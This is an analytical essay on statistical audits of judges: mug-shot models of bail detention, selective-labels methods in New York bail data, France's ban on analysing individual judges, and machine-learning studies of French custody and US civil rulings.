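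They then had 343 online workers rate real mug shots for both features on nine-point scales. Single ratings were unreliable, and two workers' grooming scores for the same photograph had a correlation of only 0.14. Averages are much more reliable. Each test photograph had about 11 grooming ratings, so by the standard formula their average has a reliability of 11 × 0.14/(1 + 10 × 0.14), or 0.64. The remaining noise probably makes the link between grooming and detention look weaker than it is, much as labelling errors make a gap between religious groups look smaller.

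### How much each feature adds

The table shows how much lower the detention rate was for defendants who scored one standard deviation higher on each feature. The known characteristics are age, sex, race, skin tone, the four psychological traits and the guesses people made from real photographs.

| Also in the regression | Heavy-faced (percentage points) | Well-groomed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
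| Nothing else | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Known characteristics | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Known characteristics and the other feature | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| All of these and the network's prediction | 1.3 | 0.2 |

Adding the known characteristics to the regression hardly changes the link with a heavy face. The link with grooming halves once heaviness is also included, and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. In that regression, heaviness adds 0.35 percentage points to the share of variation explained and grooming adds 0.03. According to the abstract, demographics and existing psychology research do not explain the two features. The evidence for this is good for heavy faces but weak for grooming.

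However, some of these controls may remove too much. If being tidy makes people look more competent, comparing only defendants who look equally competent hides part of the effect of being tidy.

None of these regressions includes the charge or the criminal record, so they can't show whether tidy defendants simply faced lighter charges. Controlling for those facts would be an obvious check, but it could also mislead. Pina-Sánchez, Hamilton and Tennant (2025) note in *Estimating Discrimination in Sentencing* that judges have discretion over many legal factors, and that controlling for these factors can bias an estimate of discrimination. A similar bias would arise here if police officers chose more serious charges for people who looked dishevelled. It would be best to report the results both with and without the case facts.

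The known characteristics explain 22 percent of the variation in the network's predictions, and adding the two new features raises this to 27 percent. Some of the remaining 73 percent is probably error, and some may reflect features that further rounds would reveal.

The researchers also checked whether people who work in the courts already knew about the two features. They asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide whom to detain. Apart from race, nobody mentioned appearance. After looking at real mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face.

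Those staff members predicted detention from the photographs about as well as the network did. Their guesses explained 1.65 percent of the variation in 360 cases, the network's predictions explained 1.66 percent, and the two together explained 3.38 percent. Because the combined figure is close to the sum of the other two, the staff and the network were apparently using different information. With so few people and cases, this is only weak evidence that the network detected something experienced lawyers miss. Experienced people may also notice things in a photograph that the network does not.

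### Predicting a decision and explaining it

A model can predict a decision accurately from features that tend to accompany it, even if those features have no effect on it. Explaining the decision requires knowing what would happen to it if a single feature changed and everything else stayed the same.

Suppose a judge sets the same bail for 1,000 defendants without ever looking at them. Of the 200 who are poor, 120 look unkempt, and of the other 800, 160 do. Half of the poor defendants and 15 percent of the others can't pay in time, regardless of how they look. The jail then holds 84 of the 280 unkempt defendants (30 percent) but only 136 of the 720 tidy ones (19 percent). A neural network trained on their photographs would correctly predict that unkempt defendants are more likely to stay in jail, even though improving their appearance would free no one. Defendants are held because they can't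 pay, so lowering bail would free some of them.

Ludwig and Mullainathan count defendants as released if the judge freed them without bail or if they paid their bail within three days of arrest, and count everyone else as detained. Their measure of the judge's decision therefore depends partly on whether the defendant could afford bail, and a photograph may show signs of poverty.

A booking photograph may also reflect intoxication, illness or a struggle with the police. The judge can learn about these from the police report or from lawyers and relatives in court, but the network had none of this information. The study tests some of these explanations by adding a measure of each to the regressions.

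| Alternative explanation | Measure used in the study | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty | Workers' ratings of social and economic status from the photograph | People who look comfortable but can't pay bail |
| Drug use | Whether the arrest was for drugs | Drug users arrested for theft or assault |
| Mental illness | Workers' ratings from the photograph | Illness that shows only in behaviour |
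| Physical illness, injury or conduct during the arrest | None | All of it |

Both features still predicted detention after these checks and after a check for "baby-faced" looks, which earlier research had linked to how people assign legal responsibility. This makes it less likely that any measured factor is the whole explanation, but doesn't rule it out, because strangers can't reliably judge finances or mental health from a photograph. In the invented example, suppose raters guess who is poor and are right 70 percent of the time, however tidy the person looks. Comparing only defendants with the same rating would shrink the false gap from 11 points to just under 10.

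Another possibility is that judges use the face as a clue to the risk of reoffending. To test this, the researchers calculated how strong a clue it would have to be. The detention rate was 6.1 percentage points higher when a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest, based on the case record, was 10 points higher, and 7.0 points higher when the photograph-based prediction was 10 points higher. If judges reacted to the face only as a sign of risk, and weighed that risk as they weigh the risk in the record, a 10-point rise in the photograph-based prediction would have to come with 11.4 points more rearrest risk (7.0/0.61), but it came with only 6.1 points more.

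Rearrest risk could therefore account for only about half of the link between the photograph and detention. Because of selective labels, the 6.1 points come only from released defendants. The researchers calculated that for rearrest risk to explain the whole link, the photograph would have to predict rearrest nearly five times as strongly among detained defendants as among released ones, which they considered implausible.

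They tentatively conclude that the pattern reflects errors by judges. The calculation doesn't quite support that, because it shows only that measured rearrest risk doesn't fully explain the pattern. It leaves out flight risk, which judges may legitimately consider and may be higher for someone without a stable home. Unpaid bail would also produce a link between faces and detention that rearrest risk doesn't explain.

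### An experiment that changed only the face

One experiment in the study varied the face while keeping the case the same. Online participants acted as judges and chose which of two defendants to detain. They saw each defendant's charge and criminal record with an artificial mug shot, which the researchers had altered at random to look more or less well-groomed, or more or less heavy-faced. There was no hearing, so appearance could not affect the outcome by making a defendant more confident or better at speaking.

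About 500 people took part for each feature. Participants were more likely to detain the less groomed and the thinner-faced defendants, but the effects were small. Reversing which of the two defendants looked better groomed changed the chance of choosing a given defendant by 1.3 percentage points (p = 0.055). Reversing which had the heavier face changed it by 1.9 points (p < 0.01). By comparison, a defendant whose charge and record put them in the riskiest tenth was 31 points more likely to be chosen than one in the safest tenth.

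The two faces in each pair differed by about four standard deviations, far more than most pairs of real defendants do. In the court data, a difference of one standard deviation went with a 2.0-point gap in detention for grooming and a 2.8-point gap for heaviness. The experiment suggests that the direct effect of these features may be much smaller than the court data imply, although the numbers are not directly comparable because choosing between two people is a different task from deciding about one. The alterations also slightly changed other aspects of the face, and the participants were not judges.

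Ludwig and Mullainathan agree that only a field experiment could settle the question. In Chicago, defendants appear on a screen while everyone else is in the courtroom, so the court could vary the screen's size and see whether appearance matters more when the face is easier to see. Software could also alter the video itself, though they think this would probably fall into a legal grey area. To test the effect of grooming, someone could help randomly chosen defendants tidy up before their hearings. This last test has the most practical appeal because the help, if it worked, would also be a cheap remedy.

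### What a search like this can discover

The researchers describe their method as a way of generating hypotheses rather than testing them, and they say the causal question is beyond the scope of the article. However, some of their wording is stronger than their evidence, which shows only that the photograph predicts detention. They write in the abstract that "the defendant's face alone matters greatly for the judge's jailing decision", and in the text they refer to "the fact that judges rely on the face".

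They are more careful to say that they are not predicting how defendants will behave, which they compare to the discredited practice of phrenology. This is easy to miss in Chicago Booth's account, which says that viewers tried to pick the "higher-risk defendant". A reader could take that to mean the more dangerous one, but the viewers were guessing whom a judge would detain. A police force or court that used the network to assess danger would be copying the judges' past decisions, including any mistakes.

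The method has clear strengths as a way of finding candidates for further study. Independent viewers named the features, other people rated them, and the ratings predicted decisions in cases that the network had not trained on. A researcher with a hunch about grooming would rarely have done this much before testing the hunch. The method also suits images, text and other records that don't come with ready-made variables.

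The method can reveal an influence only if it is in the data and people can put it into words. The network could use anything in the photograph, including clothing, but nothing outside it. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite an earlier finding that judges' decisions varied with football results. An algorithm could have discovered this only if someone had first thought to combine court records with a large archive of news stories. Viewers also have to recognise a difference before they can name it, so a pattern that matches no familiar idea would remain hidden in the network.

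## Bail decisions when outcomes are seen only for people released

Ludwig and Mullainathan had to rely on assumptions about the defendants in jail because the records cannot show which of them would have skipped court. This problem, called selective labels, affects every audit of bail judges for mistakes or discrimination.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that unpaid bail adds to the gaps in the data. An auditor can fill the gaps with a statistical model, but according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), every method of doing so depends on unverifiable assumptions.

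Researchers have found three ways to learn something about the missing outcomes. All three used New York City records from 2008 to 2013 and depend on the city having assigned judges to bail hearings more or less at random.

### Two groups and two judges

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B come up for bail with identical records. If released, 200 of the A defendants and 400 of the B defendants would miss court or commit a crime. Their records don't distinguish them from the other defendants, but the judge can partly tell them apart from things the records omit, such as whether relatives have come to the hearing.

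A fair judge releases 90 percent of defendants who would behave and 50 percent of those who would not, whatever their group. A biased judge does the same for group B, but releases only 80 percent of the group A defendants who would behave.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would behave if released | 800 | 600 |
| Would not behave | 200 | 400 |
| Fair judge releases | 720 + 100 = 820 | 540 + 200 = 740 |
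| Biased judge releases | 640 + 100 = 740 | 540 + 200 = 740 |

An auditor who compares release rates will find a gap of 8 percentage points for the fair judge and no gap for the biased one. Both findings are wrong, and controlling for the record cannot correct them, because the records are identical.

The fair judge's release rate is 40 points higher for people who would behave than for people who would not, and the groups' risks differ by 20 points. The false gap is the product of these differences, 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 points. A judge who is better at spotting risk will therefore look more biased. Releasing people by coin toss would produce no false gap.

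Checking how the released defendants behaved can also mislead the auditor. Among those the fair judge released, 12 percent of group A and 27 percent of group B misbehave. The auditor could conclude that the judge accepts more risk with group B and so favours it, the opposite of what the release rates suggested.

The auditor doesn't know each group's overall risk. If they knew that 20 percent of group A would misbehave, they would know that 800 would behave. The file shows that the fair judge released 720 of those 800 and the biased judge released 640, which gives the correct release rates of 90 and 80 percent. But the fair judge's file shows only that 100 released A defendants misbehaved and that 180 others went to jail, so the number who would misbehave if released could be anywhere from 100 to 280.

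### Strict and lenient judges with similar caseloads

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm to predict from the record whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. They then took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and simulated jailing those with the highest predicted risk, until as many people were jailed as under stricter judges. Because everyone in this pool had been released, the researchers knew whether each person had appeared in court.

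In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 180 of them miss court. A strict judge with a similar caseload releases 800, and 144 of them miss court. The strict judge prevents 36 missed appearances by jailing 100 more people. If the algorithm picks 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to jail, and 50 of those had missed court, it prevents 50 missed appearances with the same number of jail places.

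The real algorithm also chose better than the strict judges did. In a broader simulation, it reduced failures to appear in court by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing failures to appear. The paper calls these failures "crime", and they were the only risk that New York law required bail judges to consider. The simulation used estimated outcomes for jailed defendants, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison between judges.

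Kleinberg and colleagues also looked for the combined effect of everything outside the record. They trained another model to imitate the judges' own decisions using only recorded facts. If what judges noticed in the courtroom helped them, their decisions should have been better than the model's, but the model's were better. On balance, the unrecorded influences seem to have made the judges' decisions worse. This is the study's closest evidence of an extraneous influence, but the result doesn't identify which one. Some courtroom cues may have been useful and others harmful. The model was also trained on many judges' decisions, so part of its advantage may come from averaging out their disagreements.

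The economist Ashesh Rambachan, whose own method is described below, objects to pooling the judges because it assumes that they all have the same priorities, that those priorities don't vary with the defendant's characteristics, and that the judges all have equally good private information. If the lenient judges are lenient because they read people well, they will already have jailed the defendants whose danger doesn't show in the record, and the comparison will attribute the benefit to the algorithm. If some judges think jail does particular harm to the young, they will release some risky young defendants on purpose, and the comparison will count those releases as bad predictions.

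The simulated gains are also weak evidence of what happens when real judges receive an algorithm's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed such tools and concluded that comparisons between human and algorithmic predictions have had mixed results. They also found that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override the scores.

### Extending the curve to a judge who releases everyone

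Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, tried to estimate the missing number, which is the share of all white and all Black defendants who would miss court or be rearrested if everyone were released. They began by imagining a judge who is randomly assigned cases and releases nearly everyone. The misconduct rate among the people this judge released would be close to the rate for the whole group.

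No judge in New York released everyone, but some came fairly close. For each race, the researchers plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge had released. They fitted a curve through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent.

The data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges. The judges released 76.7 percent of white defendants and 69.5 percent of Black defendants. Among cases from the same court and period, the gap was 6.8 percentage points. The table gives the results for three kinds of curve, and its last column shows the average gap in release rates between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

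| Curve | White risk | Black risk | Gap at equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8 percent | 40.0 percent | 5.4 points |
| Quadratic | 31.9 percent | 39.4 percent | 5.4 points |
| Local linear | 34.6 percent | 43.6 percent | 4.2 points |

Arnold and colleagues use the most cautious estimate, 4.2 points, or 62 percent of the 6.8-point gap. The rest is the kind of false gap that the fair judge produced. By the same estimate, 87 percent of judges released white defendants more often than equally risky Black defendants.

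The result doesn't depend much on the exact curve. If white risk is 34.6 percent, Black risk would have to be 51.6 percent to remove the gap, which is close to the highest value consistent with the data, 53.6 percent. The researchers also tested their method on a known quantity. They used the record to predict misconduct for everyone, including people in jail, and checked whether a curve fitted only to released defendants would recover the true averages of those predictions. It came close, although the 95 percent interval narrowly missed the white average. This is a good check, but it covers only the part of risk that shows in the record.

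The meaning of the 4.2 points for an audit is less obvious, because Arnold and colleagues measure disparate impact, a concept in US law that concerns a practice's effects, not anyone's intentions. Disparate impact can result from prejudice, from accurate generalisations about a group, or from race-neutral rules, such as giving weight to prior arrests when the police have arrested one group more readily.

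A judge can therefore fail this test by applying one sensible rule to everybody. Suppose a judge releases every defendant whose relatives come to court and nobody else. In both groups, 20 percent of defendants with relatives present would misbehave, compared with 60 percent of the others. Relatives come for 800 of 1,000 A defendants and 600 of 1,000 B defendants. The judge then releases 640 of the 720 A defendants who would behave (89 percent), but only 480 of the 640 B defendants who would behave (75 percent). Whether that is unlawful depends partly on whether a less unequal rule would work as well. Arnold and colleagues think a disparate impact case would probably need a finding like theirs to succeed, but that such a finding might not be enough.

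The study is good evidence that, among equally risky defendants, race or something correlated with it affects who is released, but it is not direct evidence that judges react to race. Using a further model that assumes more about how judges decide, the paper found both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which judges use race as a clue to risk. The law forbids both. An auditor could use the same approach to test other suspected influences, such as time of day, by estimating risk separately for morning and afternoon defendants, but would need lenient judges in both halves of the day.

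The method works only if judges receive similar cases. In New York, the balance tests gave no clear sign of a problem (p = 0.30 for white defendants and 0.10 for Black defendants). Other courts may not meet this condition, including the Philadelphia eviction court in *How Eviction Court Governs*. The method is also harder to use for small groups. *Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System* (2022) points out that the curve requires several judges who have each handled enough defendants from the group.

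The most useful follow-up, *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2025), calculates the full range of risks that New York's records allow, without using a curve. If a lenient judge releases 95 percent of defendants, and 30 percent of the whole caseload are released and misbehave, then the true risk is between 30 and 35 percent, because anywhere from none to all of the 5 percent who were detained might have misbehaved if released. The paper's range for disparate impact is only moderately wider than the spread of estimates from different curves, and its confidence interval excludes zero. The method also doesn't require judges to agree on which defendants are riskier, a common assumption in this field that statistical tests often reject. These results make the finding of a racial disparity considerably more secure.

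The same paper shows how little researchers can learn about a remedy from such data. Kolesár and colleagues asked what would happen if the strictest 90 percent of judges had to match the release rate of the most lenient 10 percent. Random assignment alone gave no useful answer, because the stricter judges might release people whom no judge had released before. To narrow the range of possible answers, the researchers needed evidence on how often judges disagree, which they took from courts where several judges rule on the same case.

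### Whether private information could justify a judge's choices

A judge accused of mistakes can always answer that they knew something the file doesn't show. Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks whether any private information could justify the judge's decisions. He proves that some combination of priorities and private information can justify any set of decisions if the judge's priorities may depend on everything in the file, or if jailed defendants could have had any level of risk.

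Rambachan therefore adds two restrictions. First, the judge's priorities may depend on only a few recorded traits, such as race and age, while everything else matters only as evidence of risk. Second, more lenient judges' cases set an upper limit on how risky the jailed defendants could have been.

A consistent judge then applies a single risk cut-off to defendants of the same race and age. Whatever the judge knows, the people released should fall below the cut-off and the people jailed above it. The test checks for decisions that no single cut-off could explain.

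For example, take 100 defendants with good records and 100 with bad ones, all of the same race and age. Lenient judges would release 95 of the first hundred, and 8 of those would miss court. Even if the other 5 would also have missed court, that makes at most 13 of the hundred. A strict judge releases 80 of the same hundred, and 5 miss court, so at most 8 of the 20 she jails, or 40 percent, would have done so. She also releases 50 of the hundred with bad records, and 25 of them miss court. Suppose she jails anyone whose risk of missing court is above some cut-off. Her releases from the second group imply a cut-off of at least 50 percent, but her jailings from the first imply one of no more than 40 percent. No single cut-off fits both, even if she also considered things missing from the records, such as a defendant's family or manner.

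*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reports the full New York results. It tested the 25 busiest judges, who had decided 243,118 cases. Before any correction for running 25 tests, 12 to 14 judges failed, depending on which traits could affect the judges' priorities. After the correction, five to eight failed, about half as many.

The clearest mistakes involved defendants whose records put them in the safest or riskiest fifth. When the researchers tested only the middle of the range, every judge passed. The judges who failed generally treated the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. Extraneous influences could cause this, since a judge who gives weight to grooming gives less weight to the record. Ordinary difficulty in reasoning about probabilities could also cause it. The test can rule out private information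 about risk as an explanation, but it can't identify the cause of the mistakes.

An audit can still suggest where to intervene. Rambachan estimates that an algorithm that made only the decisions at the extremes, where these judges went wrong, would do at least as well as they did. Having it make every decision could make outcomes up to 25 percent worse, depending on how one weighs jailing people against missed court dates.

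The weak point is the assumption about judges' priorities. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which a judge may learn in court but the data omit. Suppose a judge is reluctant to jail married defendants, and those defendants are more likely to miss court. The judge would fail the test because of mercy, despite making no prediction errors. The researchers therefore describe their results as a joint test of the judges' predictions and the study's assumptions. The findings also may not apply to New York's judges today, because the state changed its bail law substantially in 2019.

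### What the file left out in Houston

Few researchers have gone back to find out what the private information was. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) did so for bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. They studied 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates on whether to release someone on a personal bond, which requires no cash up front. For each magistrate, they generated every small decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions about the record) that predicted the decisions about as well as the best one. They called a decision unexplainable if all of these trees predicted it incorrectly.

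Depending on the magistrate, between 2 and 33 percent of decisions could not be explained from the data. The researchers read the hearing records and arrest paperwork for a sample of these decisions and found an explanation every time. Some files contained errors, some defendants faced charges in other counties that the data didn't cover, and in other cases the magistrate had mentioned details that nobody had entered in the database. An automated audit without this check could easily have reported the unexplained decisions as arbitrary.

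The errors and the outside charges are solid explanations. The details magistrates mentioned are less convincing, because a magistrate who was tired or disliked a defendant's face would still have mentioned something about the case. A stronger check would be to mix in an equal number of ordinary decisions and have readers look for such details without knowing which were which.

The trees correctly predicted at least 85 percent of decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates, but only after the researchers had excluded the unexplainable cases. Always predicting refusal would have done nearly as well, because magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of all cases.

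Magistrates in Houston seemed oddly willing to release people whom the immigration authorities wanted to detain. Judging from the paperwork, the magistrates expected those authorities to take over the case. An unrecorded immigration hold could invalidate Rambachan's test, because it changes what the magistrate's decision will do as well as how likely the defendant is to appear. Charges in another county would not invalidate the test if they matter only as evidence of risk, because the test allows for any private information about risk.

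## Comparing individual judges in France and the United States

The New York researchers used differences between strict and lenient judges to learn about defendants. An audit can also make those differences its main finding by publishing how often each judge rules a particular way. A French lawyer published such rates in 2016, and France made doing so a crime in 2019.

### Supra Legem

Michaël Benesty, then a tax lawyer at Deloitte, wrote software in his spare time to find the rare cases that the French tax authority had lost, using machine learning to extract facts such as the subject and the winner from published rulings. After hearing that some judges were biased against foreigners, he tried the software on asylum and immigration rulings. He recounts in *The Judge Statistical Data Ban* that some judges rejected close to 100 percent of claims, in hundreds of cases a year, while others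 in the same court rejected a very low share. The differences were stable from year to year.

Benesty and his friend Anthony Sypniewski, an engineer, then built Supra Legem, a free website that gave statistics for each named judge and linked to the rulings behind them. A month before publishing their findings, they sent the slides to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Nobody replied, because the court's old browser could not open the slides. Benesty believes the court would otherwise have asked him to remove the names, and that the matter would have ended there.

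Judges from all over France wrote to Benesty. About two-thirds were angry that the site named judges and insisted that the numbers were wrong, though they could not identify an error. He replied that anyone could check the numbers by reading the linked rulings. These judges also warned that the site threatened their independence. The other third agreed that there was a problem but still objected to the naming.

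Benesty's reply works well for one kind of error, because a reader can easily see whether the program has mistaken a loss for a win. It is less useful for finding out whether the court gave one judge weaker cases. A reader would have to compare hundreds of rulings by several judges, and would know the facts only as each judge chose to describe them.

The judges' unions took their objections to an official inquiry, led by the law professor Loïc Cadiet, into the publication of court decisions. Benesty summarises their evidence in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, on his blog pommedeterresautee. One union feared that the public would label judges as for or against foreigners, and that lawyers would ask for unfavourable judges to be removed from their cases. Another expected litigants to seek out sympathetic courts, and the media and court managers to put pressure on judges who stood out. (In some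 Chinese courts, software already alerts a judge's superiors to unusual rulings.) A third wanted the names of judges and clerks removed from published decisions, but a fourth opposed this because it believed judges should not hide.

Benesty believes France's two supreme courts did not object to well-made statistics, which could help them keep the law consistent. But neither his employer nor Google, where Sypniewski worked, wanted to be associated with the project, and the site closed.

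### What a gap between two judges proves

Benesty saw no reasonable explanation for the differences because, he said, French courts assign cases to judges randomly. For example, he said that courts did not send Moroccan claims to one judge and Chinese claims to another. This rules out one kind of sorting, but it does not show that cases were assigned randomly.

Another post on his blog, *How a Side Project Became a Crime (in France)*, is more cautious. It says that his first analysis, of orders to leave France, found differences between chambers of a court as well as between judges. He writes that these differences might point to a systemic problem if they persisted after controlling for the mix of cases.

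In an invented example, two judges at the same court each hear 300 appeals in a year. Judge A rejects 291 (97 percent) and judge B rejects 180 (60 percent). The gap of 37 percentage points has a standard error of 3 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The table shows two other ways the gap could arise.

| | Weak appeals rejected | Strong appeals rejected | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
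| Random assignment, judge A | 150 of 150 | 141 of 150 | 97 percent |
| Random assignment, judge B | 120 of 150 | 60 of 150 | 60 percent |
| Sorted cases, judge A | 282 of 282 | 9 of 18 | 97 percent |
| Sorted cases, judge B | 60 of 60 | 120 of 240 | 60 percent |

In the sorted court, both judges apply the same standard, rejecting every weak appeal and half of the strong ones, so the whole gap comes from the cases they received. The sorting has to be extreme to produce a gap this large, but sorting that extreme could happen if one chamber handled a category of hopeless appeals.

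With random assignment, we can also use the gap to estimate how often the judges would disagree. If both had heard the same 300 appeals, A would have allowed about 9 and B about 120. They would have disagreed on at least 111 appeals (37 percent), if B allowed all of A's 9, and at most 129 (43 percent), if B allowed none of them. We could infer much less from equal rates, because two judges who each allow 40 percent of appeals might allow entirely different ones and so disagree on 80 percent of the caseload.

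Even with random assignment, these figures don't show which judge is wrong. A was nearly right if the law required 285 rejections, and B was nearly right if it required 190. To find out, an auditor needs a standard from outside the comparison, such as a higher court's decisions or a fresh reading of the cases by experts who don't know how the judge ruled. The figures also don't show why the judges differ. A might dislike foreigners, demand more proof, or read an unclear statute differently.

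The legal scholars Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen therefore went too far in Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019) in calling Benesty's evidence of judicial bias compelling. They relied on the large sample and the random distribution of cases, which together would be compelling evidence of disagreement, but not of bias. The judges' complaint that named statistics would push them towards the average also has some merit. If A was the one applying the law correctly, moving towards the average would make A's rulings worse.

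Sorting does happen. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) describes a study of asylum rulings by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta that compared three judges who granted asylum often with three who rarely or never did. Children and LGBTQIA+ applicants went disproportionately to the judges with low grant rates. Children did 20 percent better before the other three judges, and LGBTQIA+ applicants did 54 percent better. Zambrano takes this as proof that the outcome depends more on the judge than on the claim. But if the court was sorting applicants between judges, it may also have sent the stronger claims to the more generous judges.

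### What Article 33 forbids

Article 33 of France's justice reform of March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of "evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their actual or ...". A researcher who never meant to compare judges could therefore still break the law. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The rule is now in the codes for the ordinary courts (article L.111-13) and the administrative courts (article L.10).

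Courts may still publish decisions that name the judges, and anyone may read them. According to Benesty's blog, the ban also allows statistics on a court, a chamber, a type of case or a period. The ban was still in force in July 2025, when Zambrano reported the same wording and maximum penalties.

Langford and Madsen argue that the ban violates freedom of expression. The European Court of Human Rights allows states to restrict expression to protect the authority of their judges, but only if the restriction is proportionate. The French ban covers academic research as well as commercial products, and perhaps even ordinary legal commentary that links a doctrine to a particular judge. Langford and Madsen also find it unclear whether the ban applies abroad and how thoroughly researchers must anonymise judges to comply.

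French law lets an auditor compare courts but not individual judges, although comparing judges within the same court would give stronger evidence. No court assigns cases at random between Lyon and Paris, so a gap between the two cities may come from differences in their cases. Judges in the same court are most likely to have similar caseloads. Court averages can also hide the disagreement between judges that Benesty was looking for. If every judge in one court rejects 70 percent of appeals, and half the judges in another reject 98 percent and the rest 42 percent, both courts have a rejection rate of 70 percent.

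An audit can use code numbers instead of judges' names, though, because it only has to link rulings by the same judge. It is harder to stop readers from working out which judge each number stands for.

### Models of French custody judges

Zambrano, who teaches law at the University of Nîmes, designed his study to comply with the ban. A language model extracted the judges' names, and each was replaced with a seven-letter French word. The outcomes were extracted in a separate step, so the data never linked a real name to a result. But the study also lists each judge's city, years and number of rulings, and local lawyers could probably identify some of the judges from these details.

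The best way to compare judges is to give them the same file, as in Kahneman's noise audits. Zambrano considered this impractical because judges tend to take offence at the suggestion that they are inconsistent. He instead trained a separate model to imitate each judge and ran each model on the other judges' cases.

The data contain 18,937 rulings on where a child should live after the parents separate, from 10,306 appeal cases. The language model turned each file into a list of facts, such as what each parent had asked for, the child's wishes, and any history of abuse. Thirteen presiding judges had more than 300 rulings each, enough to train a separate model for each judge. A general model was trained on the other 11,975 rulings. Each model then predicted whether a child would live with the mother, the father or both, first in unused cases from its own judge and then in the other judges'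 cases.

Zambrano tried three algorithms. With one, a random forest, all 13 judges' own models predicted those judges' rulings better than the general model did. With each of the other two, 9 of the 13 did. A judge's model usually did worse on other judges' cases. He concludes that judges follow individual rules that are hard to substitute.

But most of the judges sat in different cities, so a model may have learned the habits of a court or the problems of local families. The published scores allow a rough check, because a few of the judges had shared a court, in Caen or Lyon. In the random forest results, a judge's own model scored about 6 points higher on average than models of judges from other courts, but only about 4 points higher than models of judges from the same court. (These are F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over the three outcomes.) This suggests the court explains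 part of the difference, although there are only 12 same-court comparisons and the test sets are small.

The split between training and test rulings may also have favoured each judge's own model. Zambrano set aside 20 percent of each judge's rulings for testing, and siblings in the same case count as separate rulings. Unless he kept siblings together, a child in the test set with one sibling would have had an 80 percent chance of that sibling being in the training set. The judge's own model would then have been trained on almost the same case, while the other judges' models would not.

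The scores are unstable. The best one, 92.85 percent, came from 63 test rulings, and it fell to 86.54 percent when Zambrano changed only how he balanced the training data. The table for another algorithm also seems to contain a copying error, because one judge's model has the same 14 scores there as in the random forest table. The duplication does not affect the conclusion, but a program that checks for duplicate rows would have found it.

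Zambrano also cites a study of the European Court of Human Rights in which a model predicted outcomes with 65 percent accuracy from the judges' surnames alone. Some of that accuracy may reflect which country was being sued rather than who the judges were. The judge elected for that country normally sits on the case, so the surnames can reveal the country, and some countries lose more often than others.

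### Citation records in US civil suits

Federal district courts in the United States say they assign cases at random. Mahari and Lera (2024) tested this in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* and then looked for judges whose decisions were predictable from their own past. The data cover 112,312 civil suits since 1880 and 2,394 judges.

The check for random assignment compared each judge's share of each type of case with how common that type was in the same circuit (a group of neighbouring districts) and decade. Only about 0.6 percent of the 18,355 comparisons showed a larger difference than chance would allow. The figure was 0.4 percent in a similar check on the kinds of parties involved, which GPT-4 had labelled.

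This is weaker support than it seems. Mahari and Lera ran so many tests that they used a strict correction to avoid false alarms. By the standard formula, a result had to have a p-value below about 0.00003 to count. Suppose 40 percent of a circuit's cases are about civil rights, but all ten of one judge's cases are. If cases were assigned at random, the chance of that would be 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, so the test would not report it. The check also covers only broad categories and could miss differences in the strength of the cases.

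Another problem is that cases were filtered after being assigned to judges. The data include only cases with a published opinion, and Mahari and Lera dropped those with unknown outcomes, which were probably settlements. A judge who wrote opinions mainly when dismissing claims would look hostile to plaintiffs. For most cases, they had to train a language model to infer the winner from the opinion. They kept only the cases where the model was confident, and it was right more than 95 percent of the time.

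Plaintiffs won about 25 percent of the suits overall, but one judge ruled for them in 107 of 158 cases (68 percent) and another in 20 of 330 (6 percent). Win rates for 38 percent of judges differed significantly from the average. However, the comparison is between judges from different regions and centuries, who could never have been assigned the same cases. Mahari and Lera acknowledge that place and time explain some of the variation.

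Mahari and Lera therefore turned to a more personal signal, the precedents that each judge cites. For each judge, they counted citations to leading cases in the first tenth of the judge's career and compressed the counts into 30 numbers. A model then used these numbers, with the date and the circuit, to predict who would win the judge's later cases. They tested the predictions separately for 224 judges, using equal numbers of wins and losses for each, so that guessing would be right half the time. The model did significantly better than guessing for 22 judges and significantly worse for two, when chance would produce about 11 of each. After a correction for multiple tests, the results remained significant for 6 to 8 percent of judges. Mahari and Lera estimate that about 50 current judges may systematically rely on extraneous factors.

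The early citations cannot have produced this result on their own. A judge's early record is the same in all of that judge's later cases, so a model that used only that record would make the same prediction every time. It would be right exactly half the time, because half the plaintiffs in each judge's test won. Any accuracy above 50 percent has to come from something that varied between the judge's cases, mainly the date and the type of case. The citations may have affected how the model used those facts, but a fair test of this would compare the model with one that had no citations.

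The numbers also need checking. The 22 judges and the other two make up 11 percent of those tested, but the methods section gives the share outside the range expected from chance as 26 percent, and the share remaining after the correction as 5 to 10 percent.

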